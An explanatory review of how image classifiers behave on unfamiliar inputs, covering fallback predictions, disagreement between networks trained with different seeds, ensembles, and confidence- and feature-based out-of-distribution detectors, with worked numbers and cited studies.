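Suppose 90 per cent of the training images belong to class A and 10 per cent to class B. If a network gives A the probability p for every image, its average cross-entropy loss is

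−0.9 log p − 0.1 log(1 − p)

A constant prediction that gives class A probability p has an average loss of 0.693 at p = 0.5, 0.325 at p = 0.9 and 0.470 at p = 0.99. The minimum is at p = 0.9, so the optimal constant prediction is 90 per cent confident in class A. A network that falls back to it will label every unfamiliar image as A, and a rule that rejects predictions with confidence below 0.8 will accept them all.

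Whether this is a mistake depends on which classes the unfamiliar images belong to. If nine in ten belong to class A, a confidence of 0.9 in A is well calibrated. If most belong to class B, for example because a new camera is in use where B is common, most of the answers are confident errors. The experiments don't cover this second case because, as Kang and colleagues note, their distance measure is informative only when the datasets have roughly the same mix of labels.

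When a network trained with squared error to predict a single number falls back to a constant, that constant is the average label, and nothing in the output shows that the network is uncertain. Rocha and colleagues consider this in some ways more dangerous than a prediction that grows without limit, because people are less likely to suspect a plausible, middling value.

Shrunken features can make other safeguards fail. *Mahalanobis++* (2025) examined a detector that compares an image's features with those of the training set. When the researchers reduced the features of OOD images to about half their length, the detector accepted all the images as in-distribution.

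### Abstaining from risky decisions

Kang and colleagues suggest choosing the loss so that the constant answer is safe. They tested this with the reward-predicting networks, which can choose the action with the highest predicted reward. With ten balanced classes, the constant answer gives abstaining the highest predicted reward, so these networks should abstain more often as the images become less familiar.

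The researchers compared three approaches on CIFAR-10, OfficeHome, Living-17 and Non-living-26, with five seeds each. The first predicted rewards. The second was a standard classifier, which does not learn to abstain because the correct class is always the best action in its training data. The third was an "oracle", a classifier that they calibrated on the unfamiliar images and that abstained when its confidence was below the ideal threshold of 0.8. If p is the probability of being right, answering earns p − 4(1 − p) = 5p − 4 on average, which is positive only when p is above 0.8.

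The reward-predicting networks, the standard classifier and the oracle earned similar rewards on familiar images. As the images became less familiar, the reward-predicting networks and the oracle abstained more often, while the standard classifier almost never did. The reward-predicting networks earned more than the standard classifier by a growing margin, and their rewards were closer to the oracle's than to the classifier's.

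The comparison favours reward prediction, because the standard classifier had no usable way to abstain. A fairer test would include an ordinary classifier that abstains when its confidence is below 0.8 and is not calibrated on the unfamiliar images. Kang and colleagues say that their method is probably not better than the best existing ones.

Class imbalance can also stop abstention from being the fallback. With classes at 90 and 10 per cent, always naming the common class scores 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × (−4) = 0.5 on average, more than the 0 for abstaining. A network that falls back to its constant output would then choose the common class every time. The designer would have to raise the penalty for a wrong answer above 9 to make abstention the fallback again, since 0.9 − 0.1 × 9 = 0.

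A later study by some of the same researchers, *Unfamiliar Finetuning Examples Control How Language Models Hallucinate* (Kang, Wallace and colleagues, 2024), found that the fallback can also depend on which training examples were hard to learn. They trained Llama 2 7B, a pretrained language model, further on multiple-choice questions with four possible answers, A to D. In one version, the correct answers to familiar questions were spread evenly over the four letters, while the answers to unfamiliar questions were always B or C. On new unfamiliar questions, the model's predictions approached an even split between B and C, which is the best constant prediction for the unfamiliar training examples but not for the whole training set.

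They then tried two sets of rewards, both giving 2 for a correct answer and −3 for a wrong one. A random guess among four options earns 0.25 × 2 − 0.75 × 3 = −1.75 on average. On unfamiliar questions, the model increasingly guessed when the reward for abstaining was −3 and increasingly abstained when it was 0.

In another experiment, the researchers trained the model to answer "I don't know" to unfamiliar training questions, and it then gave that answer more often the less familiar a new question was. This pattern disappeared when they assigned the same number of "I don't know" labels regardless of familiarity. These tests used text, so they do not show whether a pretrained image classifier also falls back to the labels of its hardest training images.

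## Networks trained on the same data that disagree on unusual images

If networks predict the class frequencies of their training data when an image is unfamiliar, then networks trained on the same dataset should make the same prediction for that image. Researchers can test this by training networks that differ only in their random seed and comparing their predictions on unfamiliar images.

### Fifty networks that differ only in their seed

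In *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, researchers trained ResNet-50 on ImageNet 50 times with different seeds. They also made 30 versions of BiT, a larger ResNet pretrained on about 300 million images. All 30 started from the same pretrained weights and differed only in the seed and the method of setting the new weights for ImageNet.

They tested the networks on photographs with strong artificial corruptions, and on ObjectNet, a collection that shows familiar kinds of object in varied settings and arrangements. The table gives mean accuracy, with the standard deviation between runs in brackets, in percentage points:

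| Test images | ResNet-50 | BiT |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary ImageNet | 75.9% (0.1) | 86.2% (0.1) |
| Pixelated | 19.7% (2.4) | 55.5% (0.8) |
| Changed contrast | 9.1% (0.8) | 46.2% (1.9) |
| Motion blur | 10.0% (0.7) | 51.5% (0.8) |
| Changed brightness | 60.7% (0.3) | 72.3% (0.2) |
| ObjectNet | 25.9% (0.2) | 52.0% (0.5) |

The 50 ResNets were almost equally accurate on ordinary photographs. On pixelated ones, the standard deviation of their accuracy was more than twenty times as large, and two standard deviations either side of the mean covers about 15 to 24.5 per cent. With 50,000 test photographs, random errors alone would produce a standard deviation of only about 0.2 percentage points. A network's accuracy on ordinary images was a poor predictor of its accuracy on corrupted ones.

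On ObjectNet, the ResNets' accuracy hardly varied, but similar scores can hide different answers. The researchers also counted how often two networks gave the same image different labels:

| Network | ImageNet | ImageNet, classes shared with ObjectNet | ObjectNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 16.0% | 24.5% | 50.9% |
| BiT | 6.4% | 9.4% | 25.3% |

Two ResNets with nearly the same score disagreed on about half of the ObjectNet images. Some increase from ImageNet was to be expected, because two networks that are both right must agree, and they are rarely both right on ObjectNet. Pretraining on far more data reduced the disagreement but did not remove it.

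The ResNets trained with different seeds also shared many errors. They agreed on 49.1 per cent of the ObjectNet images. Two networks with an average accuracy of 25.9 per cent can't both be right on more than about 26 per cent of the images, so a typical pair gave the same wrong label on at least 23 per cent.

Confidence can also depend on the seed. The same study trained ten networks to detect diabetic eye disease in photographs of the retina. Their performance varied more on images from a type of camera missing from the training data than on the standard test set. Two of these networks had nearly identical calibration on each of the four familiar camera types, but clearly different calibration on the new one.

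### Measuring disagreement inside an ensemble

An ensemble of separately trained networks is a practical way to measure disagreement. In *Simple and Scalable Predictive Uncertainty Estimation using Deep Ensembles*, Lakshminarayanan, Pritzel and Blundell (2016) trained each network on the whole dataset, with its own random starting weights and random order of examples. They then averaged the networks' predicted probabilities and measured the entropy of the average.

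High entropy can have two causes. If two networks each give two classes a probability of 0.5, the average is even because both networks are unsure. If one gives 0.99 and 0.01 and the other gives 0.01 and 0.99, the average is just as even, although both networks are nearly certain. The following identity separates the two cases:

entropy of the average = average entropy of the members + average divergence of the members from the average

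The divergence is the Kullback–Leibler divergence. With natural logarithms, the two terms on the right are 0.693 and 0 in the first case, and 0.056 and 0.637 in the second.

As an ensemble of networks grows, the entropy of its averaged prediction may rise. The average entropy of the individual networks should not depend on how many there are, so such a rise must come from disagreement between them. Lakshminarayanan and colleagues found this rise in three tests: digit networks shown letters from the NotMNIST collection, house-number networks shown CIFAR-10 pictures, and ImageNet networks trained only on dogs and shown other things. The digit networks agreed most on the letter "I", which looks like the digit 1 in their training data.

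In *Can You Trust Your Model's Uncertainty?* (2019), Ovadia, Nado and colleagues compared ensembles of ten networks with other methods on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet images with 16 kinds of corruption. When the corruption was heavy, the ensembles were more accurate and better calibrated. A single network with twice as many filters did not improve in the same way, so the benefit must come from averaging networks whose errors differ, not from size alone.

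Even so, every method's calibration got worse as the corruption increased. When Ovadia and colleagues showed NotMNIST letters to networks trained on digits, most methods produced highly confident predictions. Variational inference, a Bayesian method, performed best on the digit tasks, ahead of ensembles.

### Weights that training never changes

A classifier with two input pixels shows how the random seed can determine an answer. Its logit is w₁x₁ + w₂x₂, where x₁ and x₂ are the pixel values, and the two-class softmax turns the logit into the probability p of the first class. With cross-entropy loss, each training example changes w₂ in proportion to (p − y)x₂, where y is 1 for the first class and 0 for the second. If pixel 2 is 0 in every training image, w₂ keeps its random initial value.

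Suppose one seed sets w₂ to +0.3 and another sets it to −0.3. The two classifiers give identical predictions for every image in which pixel 2 is 0, so no ordinary test can distinguish them. If pixel 1 contributes 1 to the logit and pixel 2 is 5, the logits are 1 + 1.5 = 2.5 and 1 − 1.5 = −0.5. The probabilities are then 0.92 and 0.38, so the classifiers choose different classes. If pixel 2 is 20, the probabilities are 0.999 and 0.007, so the classifiers still disagree, both with high confidence.

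If pixel 2 can't exceed 1, the probabilities are 0.79 and 0.67, so the class is the same. But a real image can have many such pixels. If 100 of them are set to 1, and each has a weight of +0.3 or −0.3 with equal chance, their total contribution has a standard deviation of 3. About 38 per cent of seeds would then produce a network that outputs the second class, even though pixel 1 still contributes 1 in favour of the first.

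The data can also leave a combination of weights undetermined. If two pixels always have equal values during training, their weights change by equal amounts, so the difference between the weights keeps its initial value. The underspecification study gives a similar example from epidemics. Early in an outbreak, case numbers grow at a rate of β − 1/D, where β is the transmission rate and D is the average length of an infection in days. This growth rate is 0.3 both when β = 0.5 and D = 5 and when β = 0.4 and D = 10. Pairs like these fit the early data equally well, but the peaks they predict can differ by orders of magnitude.

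Melamed, Yehudai and Vardi (2023), in *Adversarial Examples Exist in Two-Layer ReLU Networks for Low Dimensional Linear Subspaces*, extend the argument to ReLU networks with one hidden layer. They assume that the training images vary in only some directions of the input space and not at all in the other ℓ directions. Training never changes the first-layer weights along these unused directions. If the network has d inputs and m hidden units, of which k are active for a given image, then with high probability the gradient of the output along the unused directions has a length of at least

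√(kℓ / (2md))

If half the units are active and half the directions are unused, the gradient along the unused directions has a length of about 0.35. A step of roughly 3 along it would then cancel an output of 1, if the gradient stays constant. For comparison, an image of 784 pixels with values of about 1 has a length of 28.

According to a second theorem in the same paper, moving along a single unused direction can change the label of any image in the space of the training data, though the size of the step depends on the image. The proof requires far more unused directions than hidden units. For images with 784 pixels, this limits the network to at most three hidden units, so the theorem does not cover any practical image classifier. The bound on the gradient does not have this restriction.

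This direction depends on the network's untrained initial weights, so a different random seed would produce a different direction. The underspecification study analysed the consequence for simplified, very wide networks with random first-layer weights. In such networks, a small shift of the inputs can be chosen to triple one network's error while hardly affecting a second network that is equally accurate on ordinary data.

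Real images only come close to satisfying the theorems' assumption. Melamed and colleagues report that 153 directions account for 95 per cent of the variance in MNIST, and 216 of 3,072 do so in CIFAR-10. The images still vary a little along the remaining directions, so the weights along those directions receive small updates instead of none.

The theory also suggests two remedies: smaller initial weights, and weight decay, which shrinks every weight slightly at each training step. After T steps with learning rate η and decay strength λ, weight decay has multiplied an untrained weight by (1 − ηλ)^T. With η = 0.1, λ = 0.0001 and 100,000 steps, this factor is 0.37, so the weights of ±0.3 in the two-pixel example become about ±0.11. With pixel 2 at 5, the two classifiers then give probabilities of 0.83 and 0.61 and agree on the class.

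Melamed and colleagues tested smaller initial weights in a three-layer network, using MNIST digits reduced to 32 directions. With smaller initial weights, an attacker restricted to directions in which the training data did not vary had to change the image more to alter the network's label. The smaller weights made almost no difference to attacks along the directions in which the data varied.

### A mark in the corner of a digit image

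Melamed and colleagues leave convolutional networks to future work, so this account of image borders is inferred from the mechanism rather than from experiments. MNIST digits are centred in the frame, and the outermost pixels are nearly always black, with a value of 0. If every unit in the first layer has its own weight for every pixel, the weights for the border pixels stay close to their random initial values, so the effect of a stroke in the corner would depend on the seed.

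Convolutional filters avoid this problem because their shared weights have learned from strokes near the centre. But the problem can recur in the final layers. LeNet, for example, has fully connected layers after its convolutions, with a separate weight for each location in each feature map. If a filter's output in the corner is 0 for every training digit, training never changes the weights that multiply this output.

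If a corner unit's output is a constant such as 0.2 during training, the weights applied to it change, but they only add a constant to the bias. Training then determines the combined effect of the weights and the bias, but not how the network should respond if the corner output rises to 1. In deeper networks, a corner unit's receptive field may include part of the digit. In that case its output varies during training, and training can adjust the weights applied to it in response to that variation.

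Global pooling removes the separate weights for each location. Each pooled feature has one weight per class, and training adjusts that weight using strokes anywhere in the image. Apart from the effects of padding, a stroke in the corner should contribute about as much as one in the centre, so networks trained from different seeds should agree more often. They could still disagree if the stroke creates a combination of features that never occurred in training.

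Weight decay would also reduce disagreement, by shrinking the untrained weights until the network almost ignores the corner. The networks would then agree even if the corner contained something important. Training does adjust the weights for border pixels that vary with the class, as the sky strips around aeroplanes did, so the networks should agree there too.

Ovadia and colleagues found that LeNet became less accurate as they rotated digits or moved them sideways, whichever method they used to estimate uncertainty. Their experiment doesn't test the argument, because they didn't isolate the border or compare the labels given by networks with different seeds. A direct test would be to add strokes to the corners of test digits and count how often networks with different seeds change their answers. Comparing fully connected layers with global pooling, each with and without weight decay, would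 show whether the untrained weights are responsible.

### When retrained networks give the same answer

Networks trained separately on the same data can still give the same label to images unlike any in the training set. Dai (2020), in *What do CNN neurons learn*, found that a network trained on CIFAR-10 labelled nearly all random-noise images as birds. The label was still "bird" after retraining from different initial weights, and with other architectures such as VGG16.

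Dai checked the last layer and found that "bird" did not have the largest bias and that the features' contribution was not small, so the networks defaulting to a constant answer set by the biases doesn't explain this result. Dai doesn't report confidences for these predictions, so the networks may have been sure of "bird" or rated it only slightly above the other nine classes.

Neither the random initial weights nor the architecture favours any class on average, so the preference for "bird" must come from the training images, as Dai also suspects. None of these images shows pure noise, and it is not known why they lead networks to label noise as "bird". A different function could fit all of them and label noise as "truck", so the answer also depends on the kinds of function that convolutional networks tend to learn from the images.

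In the two-pixel classifier, the training method can determine the effect of pixel 2 without any evidence from the data. If every run starts with w₂ = 0, then w₂ stays at 0, and every network gives a probability of 0.73 however bright pixel 2 is. The networks agree even though no training example has tested whether pixel 2 matters. Starting w₂ at a different value would reveal this, but changing the seed would not.

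If networks trained with different random seeds disagree on an image, the training data do not determine the prediction, but agreement between them does not show that the data do determine it. The underspecification study calls its experiments a conservative test because they explore only some of the networks that would fit the data equally well. Comparing different architectures is a broader test. Different networks share some errors on unusual poses, which is some evidence that the data determine those errors, but the networks still have much in common, including their training images and similar training objectives.

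Agreement between networks can still help to estimate their accuracy. *Agreement-on-the-Line* (2022) covers cases in which networks' accuracy on shifted images is close to a linear function of their accuracy on ordinary ones. In these cases, agreement between pairs of networks on shifted images is related to their agreement on ordinary images by a line with nearly the same slope and intercept. Measuring agreement requires no labels, so researchers can fit this line using unlabelled images and then use it to predict accuracy on shifted images.

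Suppose two networks' agreement on shifted images is 1.5 times their agreement on ordinary images, minus 0.6. A network with 0.9 accuracy on ordinary images should then have an accuracy of about 1.5 × 0.9 − 0.6 = 0.75 on shifted ones. The pattern held across a wide range of networks and datasets, but the paper does not claim it is universal.

This method relates two lines and doesn't treat agreement as accuracy. The ResNets agreed on 49.1 per cent of ObjectNet images but were right on only 25.9 per cent. The method also estimates accuracy over a whole test set, so it can't confirm an individual answer. The networks agreed completely on Dai's noise images, even though no answer could have been right.

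### The size and position of confident regions

Networks can disagree confidently because the regions of image space where they are confident extend far beyond the training images. In *What does a deep neural network confidently perceive?*, Fort, Cubuk and colleagues (2022) estimated the dimension of these regions for CIFAR-10, where each image consists of 3,072 numbers.

The method relies on how flat shapes intersect. In three dimensions, a random line will almost always cross a plane but almost always miss another line. Two flat shapes usually meet if their dimensions add up to at least the dimension of the space.

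The researchers started from a training image, chose random directions, and searched for an image of another class by changing the original only along those directions. They repeated the search ten times for each number of directions, and counted a class as reached when its probability was 50 per cent. If the search begins to succeed with 60 directions, the region for that class has an effective dimension of about 3,072 − 60 = 3,012.

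In a ResNet-20 with more than 90 per cent accuracy, the region for every class had an effective dimension above 3,000, so fewer than 72 random directions were enough to reach any class. Some of the images reached may have had impossible pixel values, because the directions extend without limit. The more accurate and more robust networks tended to have regions of higher dimension, so large regions are not a fault in themselves.

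Fort and colleagues also describe an ensemble as highly confident only where the confident regions of its members overlap. For example, two networks can give a class an average probability of at least 0.95 only if each gives it at least 0.90. Averaging therefore lowers confidence where the position of a confident region depends on the seed, but not where all the members share the region, as they might for Dai's noise images.

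In *The geometry of neural network decision boundaries*, Paiton, Schultheiss and colleagues (2026) took 100 ordinary CIFAR-10 test images and looked for the smallest change to each that altered its label, then for the smallest such change at right angles to the first, and so on. The distance to the boundary between classes grew slowly with each new direction. In a normally trained network, the changes became visible to people only after about 50 directions. The boundary also usually stayed close when the researchers combined the directions at random.

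Paiton and colleagues found that the boundaries' curvature was consistent across seeds and architectures. The training method mattered more, since training on adversarial images flattened the boundaries and moved them further from the test images. Two networks can have equally curved boundaries in different places, just as two circles of equal radius can have different centres, and so put the same unusual image on opposite sides. Paiton and colleagues also took measurements only around images that the networks classified correctly, so their results do not show how closely the boundaries of different networks match far from the training data.

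## Using confidence to recognise unfamiliar images

Comparing several networks can expose an unreliable prediction, but it requires training all of them. Checking the confidence that a single network already gives takes less computation. Networks are often much too confident about unfamiliar images, but they are usually even more confident about images like their training data. If the difference is large enough, lower confidence than usual can serve as a warning.

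*A Baseline for Detecting Misclassified and Out-of-Distribution Examples in Neural Networks* (Hendrycks and Gimpel, 2016) turned this idea into a test that flags an image as out-of-distribution if its largest softmax probability is below a threshold. According to *A Unified Survey on Anomaly, Novelty, Open-Set, and Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2021), the 2016 paper coined the term "out-of-distribution detection", and its test was still hard to beat five years later.

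### Why the ranking can be good when the confidence is too high

Hendrycks and Gimpel measured success mainly by AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. Here, AUROC is the probability that a randomly chosen ordinary image gets a higher confidence than a randomly chosen OOD image. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1.

Suppose three ordinary images get confidences of 0.99, 0.97 and 0.90, and two OOD images get 0.95 and 0.80. The ordinary image has the higher confidence in five of the six possible pairs of one ordinary image and one OOD image, so the AUROC is 5/6, or about 0.83. Halving all five confidences would not change the AUROC, because it depends only on their order.

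The researchers trained a small fully connected network on MNIST and a wide ResNet on each of the two CIFAR datasets:

| Training set | Unfamiliar images | Mean confidence on them | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | Photographs of scenes | 72% | 0.95 |
| CIFAR-10 | Random noise | 77% | 0.97 |
| CIFAR-100 | Photographs of scenes | 56% | 0.91 |
| CIFAR-100 | Random noise | 77% | 0.88 |
| MNIST | Grey CIFAR-10 pictures | 87% | 0.95 |
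| MNIST | Printed letters | 92% | 0.85 |
| MNIST | Random noise | 91% | 0.90 |

The digit network had a mean confidence of 91 per cent on noise images, which contain no digits. But across pairs of one digit image and one noise image, the network's confidence was higher on the digit image 90 per cent of the time.

Softmax can give an unfamiliar image high confidence and still rank it below an ordinary one. With two classes, a gap of 5 between the logits gives a confidence of 0.993, and a gap of 3 gives 0.953. Many unfamiliar images produce smaller gaps because, as Kang and colleagues found, their features shrink as they pass through the network. A threshold of 0.5 would still accept most of the noise images, so a useful threshold has to be based on the network's confidences on ordinary images and may be very close to 1.

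Noise and scenes are also easy to distinguish from the small pictures of single objects in CIFAR-10. The lowest AUROC in the table is for printed letters, which share strokes and shapes with handwritten digits.

### False alarms when unfamiliar images are rare

To use the test, someone has to choose a threshold. A common choice accepts 95 per cent of ordinary images, and researchers then report the share of OOD images that also pass. They call this the false-positive rate at 95 per cent, or FPR95. (The "positives" here are the images the test accepts as ordinary, so a false positive is a missed OOD image, not a false alarm.)

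Suppose a system processes 10,000 images, of which 100 are out-of-distribution (OOD). If the confidence threshold flags 5 per cent of the 9,900 ordinary images and half of the OOD images, it flags 495 ordinary images and 50 OOD ones, so only about 9 per cent of the flags are correct. Even if it flagged all 100 OOD images, only about 17 per cent of the flags would be correct.

If half of the 10,000 images were OOD, the same threshold would flag 250 ordinary images and 2,500 OOD ones, so 91 per cent of the flagged images would be OOD. The AUROC and FPR95 are the same in both cases, since neither depends on how common OOD images are.

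Li, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions*, tested 14 ImageNet classifiers, including ResNets, newer convolutional networks and transformers. With confidence and other scores calculated from the logits, the average FPR95 was above 60 per cent, so assuming that half the OOD images get through is not pessimistic.

Because AUROC is less informative when one group is much larger than the other, Hendrycks and Gimpel also reported the area under the precision-recall curve (AUPR). This summarises the share of flags that are right as the test catches more of its targets. Random flagging gives an AUPR equal to the targets' share of the images. When they used the digit network's confidence to find its own errors on MNIST, the AUROC was 0.97, but the AUPR was only 48 per cent, because 1.7 per cent of the digits were errors. For scenes shown to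 the CIFAR-10 network, the AUPR was 97 per cent, but two thirds of the images in that test were scenes.

### Photographs selected to defeat the test

Hendrycks, Zhao and colleagues (2019), in *Natural Adversarial Examples*, built a much harder collection called ImageNet-O. They started from ImageNet-22K, a larger set of photographs, and removed the 1,000 standard ImageNet classes. From the rest, they kept photographs that a ResNet-50 assigned to a standard class with high confidence, and chose 2,000 good examples by hand. Because these photographs were gathered in the same way as the training images, a detector cannot rely on differences in style.

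The researchers mixed these photographs with ordinary ones from 200 ImageNet classes and ranked them all by confidence. A random ranking would give an AUPR of about 16.7 per cent. ResNet-34 scored 16.0 per cent and ResNeXt-50, a variant of ResNet, scored 16.4. Larger networks did slightly better, with 20.5 per cent for ResNeXt-101 and 21.1 for DPN-98, another convolutional design.

The researchers kept a photograph only if the confidence test had already failed on it with a ResNet-50, so poor scores for that network were guaranteed. The scores for the other networks are more informative, because they show that different convolutional networks are wrongly confident about many of the same photographs. But scores on photographs selected this way do not show how often the test fails on new kinds of object. The selection may also favour networks that differ from ResNet-50, since nobody removed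 the photographs on which the test works for those networks.

Hendrycks and colleagues add that ImageNet-O becomes trivial for a network trained on ImageNet-22K. A model with a very large training set may therefore score well only because it saw the test classes during training.

Mistakes in a benchmark can matter as much as deliberate selection. *Decodable but Not Detectable* (2026) describes a benchmark whose OOD set contained one of the classes used in training. Removing that class raised a detector's AUROC from 0.326 to 0.911.

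### Detectors based on logits, features and outlier images

Confidence ignores how large the logits are overall, so it is the same for the logits 2, 1 and 0 as for −8, −9 and −10. The energy score distinguishes the two lists. In *Exploiting Local Flatness for Efficient Out-of-Distribution Detection*, Park, Jung and colleagues (2026) write it as

E(x) = log Σ_k exp(z_k)

where z_k is the logit of class k. This gives 2.41 for the first list and −7.59 for the second. A detector based on it flags images with low scores.

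Other detectors compare an image's features with those of the training images. The Mahalanobis detector does this with the features that enter the final layer:

s(x) = −min_c (φ(x) − μ_c)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (φ(x) − μ_c)

Here φ(x) is the image's list of features, μ_c is the average list for training images of class c, and Σ is the covariance, which measures how much the features vary and how they vary together. Suppose two unrelated features have variances of 4 and 1, and an image is 2 units from the nearest class average in both. Its squared distance is 2²/4 + 2²/1 = 5. The second feature contributes four times as much as the first because a deviation of 2 is more unusual for a feature that varies less.

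Outlier exposure changes the training instead. It shows the network a second collection of images and trains it to give every class the same probability on them:

L = average of ℓ(f(x), y) over training images + α × average of ℓ(f(x′), u) over outlier images

In this formula, ℓ is the cross-entropy loss, y is the correct label, u assigns equal probability to every class, and α sets how much the outliers count. With ten classes, the loss on an outlier is about 6.12 if the network gives one class a probability of 0.99 and splits the rest equally among the others, and 2.30 if it gives all ten the same probability. The method resembles Hein and colleagues' training on noise, but its outliers are usually real images.

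Choosing which outliers to train on is difficult. *AP-OOD* (2026), which studies text, says that developers can rarely collect data fully representative of what a system will encounter, so they use a large, varied dataset instead. *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems* (2025) notes that detectors trained on labelled examples of both familiar and unfamiliar data tend to perform best, but need complete and relevant data.

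Li and colleagues trained a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 with and without outlier exposure. Outlier exposure improved detection of most collections of unfamiliar photographs but not of MNIST digits, which look very different from the outliers used in training. It also lowered accuracy on CIFAR-10 classes with a changed appearance by more than 10 per cent, because the network had learned to give low confidence to a wide range of images.

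Adding a class for "anything else" has a similar weakness, as it did with Nguyen and colleagues' patterns. Li and colleagues taught a network to recognise keyboards and porcupines, using cups and skyscrapers as examples of the extra class. The network put bottles and cans in the extra class, but not hamsters and mice, which are more like porcupines than like cups.

### Convolutional networks, transformers and large pretrained models

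Claros-Olivares and Brockmeier (2025), in *A Systematic Analysis of Out-of-Distribution Detection Under Representation and Training Paradigm Shifts*, compared 22 scores for detecting out-of-distribution (OOD) images on VGG-13, a convolutional network, and on a vision transformer. They trained the networks on four sets of small photographs, with five seeds each, and grouped the OOD collections as near, middle or far by how much their content differed from the training images. They measured how often a system would accept an image and be wrong about it, averaged over all thresholds.

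| Task | Best scores on VGG-13 | Best scores on the transformer |
|---|---|---|
| Finding errors on ordinary images | Confidence and similar scores | Confidence and similar scores |
| Near OOD images | Energy and largest logit | No clear winner |
| Middle OOD images | Energy and feature geometry | Mainly reconstruction of the features |
| Far OOD images | Feature geometry | Several, mostly based on what a reconstruction misses |

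A reconstruction score measures how well a few common patterns in the training features can reproduce an image's features. The VGG networks started from random weights and the transformer from pretrained ones, so comparing them does not isolate the effect of using convolutions.

The researchers also tried to predict which scores would work for a new network using only measurements of its training features, such as how tightly each class clusters. They fitted the prediction on VGG-13 and applied it to ResNet-18. The best score on the predicted shortlist performed much closer to the best available score than any fixed choice did. This is partly because a shortlist contains about eight scores instead of one, but the predicted shortlists also beat random ones of equal length. On 47 ImageNet models, however, random shortlists did about as well.

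A more accurate classifier does not always make a better detector of unfamiliar images. *One Model, Many Behaviors* (2026) tested 21 detectors on 56 versions of ResNet-50 trained in different ways. Average detection performance improved with classification accuracy up to a point and then declined.

Shin and Kim (2026), in *A Canary in the Neural Mine*, studied a different task: ranking a network's correct predictions above its wrong ones when familiar objects look unusual. Their test images included 75 combinations of artificial corruption and severity, difficult natural photographs, and artistic renditions. The table gives the average AUROC for telling correct predictions from wrong ones:

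| Network | Type | Confidence | Energy | Mahalanobis | Combined score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EfficientNet-B4 | Convolutional | 0.832 | 0.675 | 0.776 | 0.841 |
| ConvNeXt-B | Newer convolutional | 0.853 | 0.760 | 0.807 | 0.858 |
| ViT-B/16 | Transformer | 0.854 | 0.774 | 0.423 | 0.855 |

Ranking by confidence gives ConvNeXt-B and ViT-B/16 almost the same score. DINOv2, a transformer pretrained without labels, scores 0.852. So for this task, neither transformers nor large-scale pretraining has a clear advantage over a modern convolutional network. Confidence also ranks better than energy and Mahalanobis distance in all three rows. On the transformer, Mahalanobis distance is worse than chance, which means that in most pairs the wrong prediction had the more typical features.

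The combined score in the last column is Shin and Kim's own method. It first removes the 512 directions in which the training features vary most, because these mainly separate the classes and confidence already reflects them. It then measures how far the rest of an image's features are from those of training images in the predicted class, and combines this distance with confidence. By their main measure, it matched or improved on confidence in 382 of 385 comparisons, although the average gains in the table are below 0.01. The method cannot help when an unusual image looks entirely typical of the wrong class.

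Large pretrained models have a clearer advantage in recognising new classes. Li and colleagues found that detection generally improved with model size and pretraining. But even with the largest DINOv2 model, the best of the six existing methods they compared did worse than a simple classifier trained on both ordinary and OOD features. Newer detectors have brought modest gains. Park and colleagues, for example, report average improvements over earlier methods of 1.63 per cent in AUROC and 2.30 per cent in FPR95.

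How much the images differ from the training data matters more than these gains. *Beyond the Class Subspace* (2026) used eight datasets, each containing a single type of image. One distance-based detector, using the features of a separate "teacher" model, had an FPR95 of 1.09 per cent on images of another type but 81.21 per cent on unseen classes of the same type.

### Whether ordinary images are enough to learn from

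Most detectors learn only from ordinary images and must recognise any other image as unfamiliar. Fang, Li and Liu (2024) proved in *On the Learnability of Out-of-distribution Detection* that this is impossible under several sets of conditions.

One obstacle is that some unfamiliar images look identical to familiar ones. For example, no detector given only the picture can accept every handwritten zero and also flag every "o" that looks identical to one, even if it is trained on more examples of familiar images.

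Even if no picture belongs to both groups, a finite training set may not be enough to determine which group a new picture belongs to. Suppose that none of the sevens in the training set has a bar through the stem. Barred sevens may be a rare part of the ordinary data, or they may come only from the OOD source. The training set is the same in either case, so a detector must treat a barred seven the same way and will be wrong in one of them.

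Fang and colleagues point out that some of the conditions for their impossibility results may not hold in practice. In *A Closer Look at the Learnability of Out-of-Distribution (OOD) Detection*, Garov and Chaudhuri (2025) examined which extra assumptions make the problem solvable. They proved that it is solvable if every ordinary image is more than some known distance τ from every OOD image, but that keeping the two groups separate is not enough without such a distance.

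Their method accepts only inputs that cannot be OOD, given the training examples and the assumption. Here, those are the inputs within τ of a training example, because no OOD input can be that close to an ordinary one. If inputs are single numbers, the training examples are 1, 2 and 4, and τ is 1, the detector accepts everything from 0 to 5. At first it may reject ordinary inputs such as 5.5, but these errors become rarer as the training set grows.

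The number of examples needed can depend on how widely the ordinary inputs are spread. If they all lie in a region of limited size, as images do because pixel values have limits, a fixed number of examples is enough for every case. But in a space with thousands of dimensions, that may be far more examples than anyone could collect. Two photographs of the same dog can also differ more in pixel values than two photographs of different animals, so the assumption is more plausible for a network's features than for raw pixels.

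Garov and Chaudhuri also prove that detection is learnable if the groups do not overlap and the probability density of one of them changes smoothly. They suggest that practical detectors may work because real data and benchmarks have properties like these. The theory therefore allows useful detectors, but a detector that works on one kind of unfamiliar image may fail on another.

### Detectors that answer a different question

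Li and colleagues object that existing detectors do not determine whether an image comes from a different source than the training data. A confidence test checks whether the network is unsure which known label to choose, and a distance test checks whether the image has unusual features. Either result can be correct and still be useless for recognising an OOD image.

Many ordinary ImageNet photographs are ambiguous because they show objects from several classes, so it is reasonable for a network to spread its probability among them. When the researchers used logit-based scores to distinguish such photographs from ones of unseen classes, the AUROC was only about 0.6. Conversely, networks were about as confident on pictures of striped textures as on ordinary photographs.

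Features can fail to reveal unfamiliar images because a network learns only what helps it distinguish its own classes. The researchers trained a ResNet-18 to distinguish aeroplanes, cats and trucks, which it did with 95 per cent accuracy. When they then showed it dogs, whose features its training had not required it to separate from those of cats, the two overlapped almost completely. The Mahalanobis detector's AUROC was 0.537, barely above chance. *Domain Feature Collapse* (2025) similarly argues that knowing an image is an X-ray doesn't help a network diagnose disease from X-rays, so the network may be unable to recognise when an image is not an X-ray.

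Even when the features contain the right information, a detector may have no way to identify which of them to use. Keeping only the most useful feature directions raised the Mahalanobis detector's AUROC by more than 10 percentage points on average. But finding those directions required the OOD images, and directions chosen for one OOD collection made detection worse on others.

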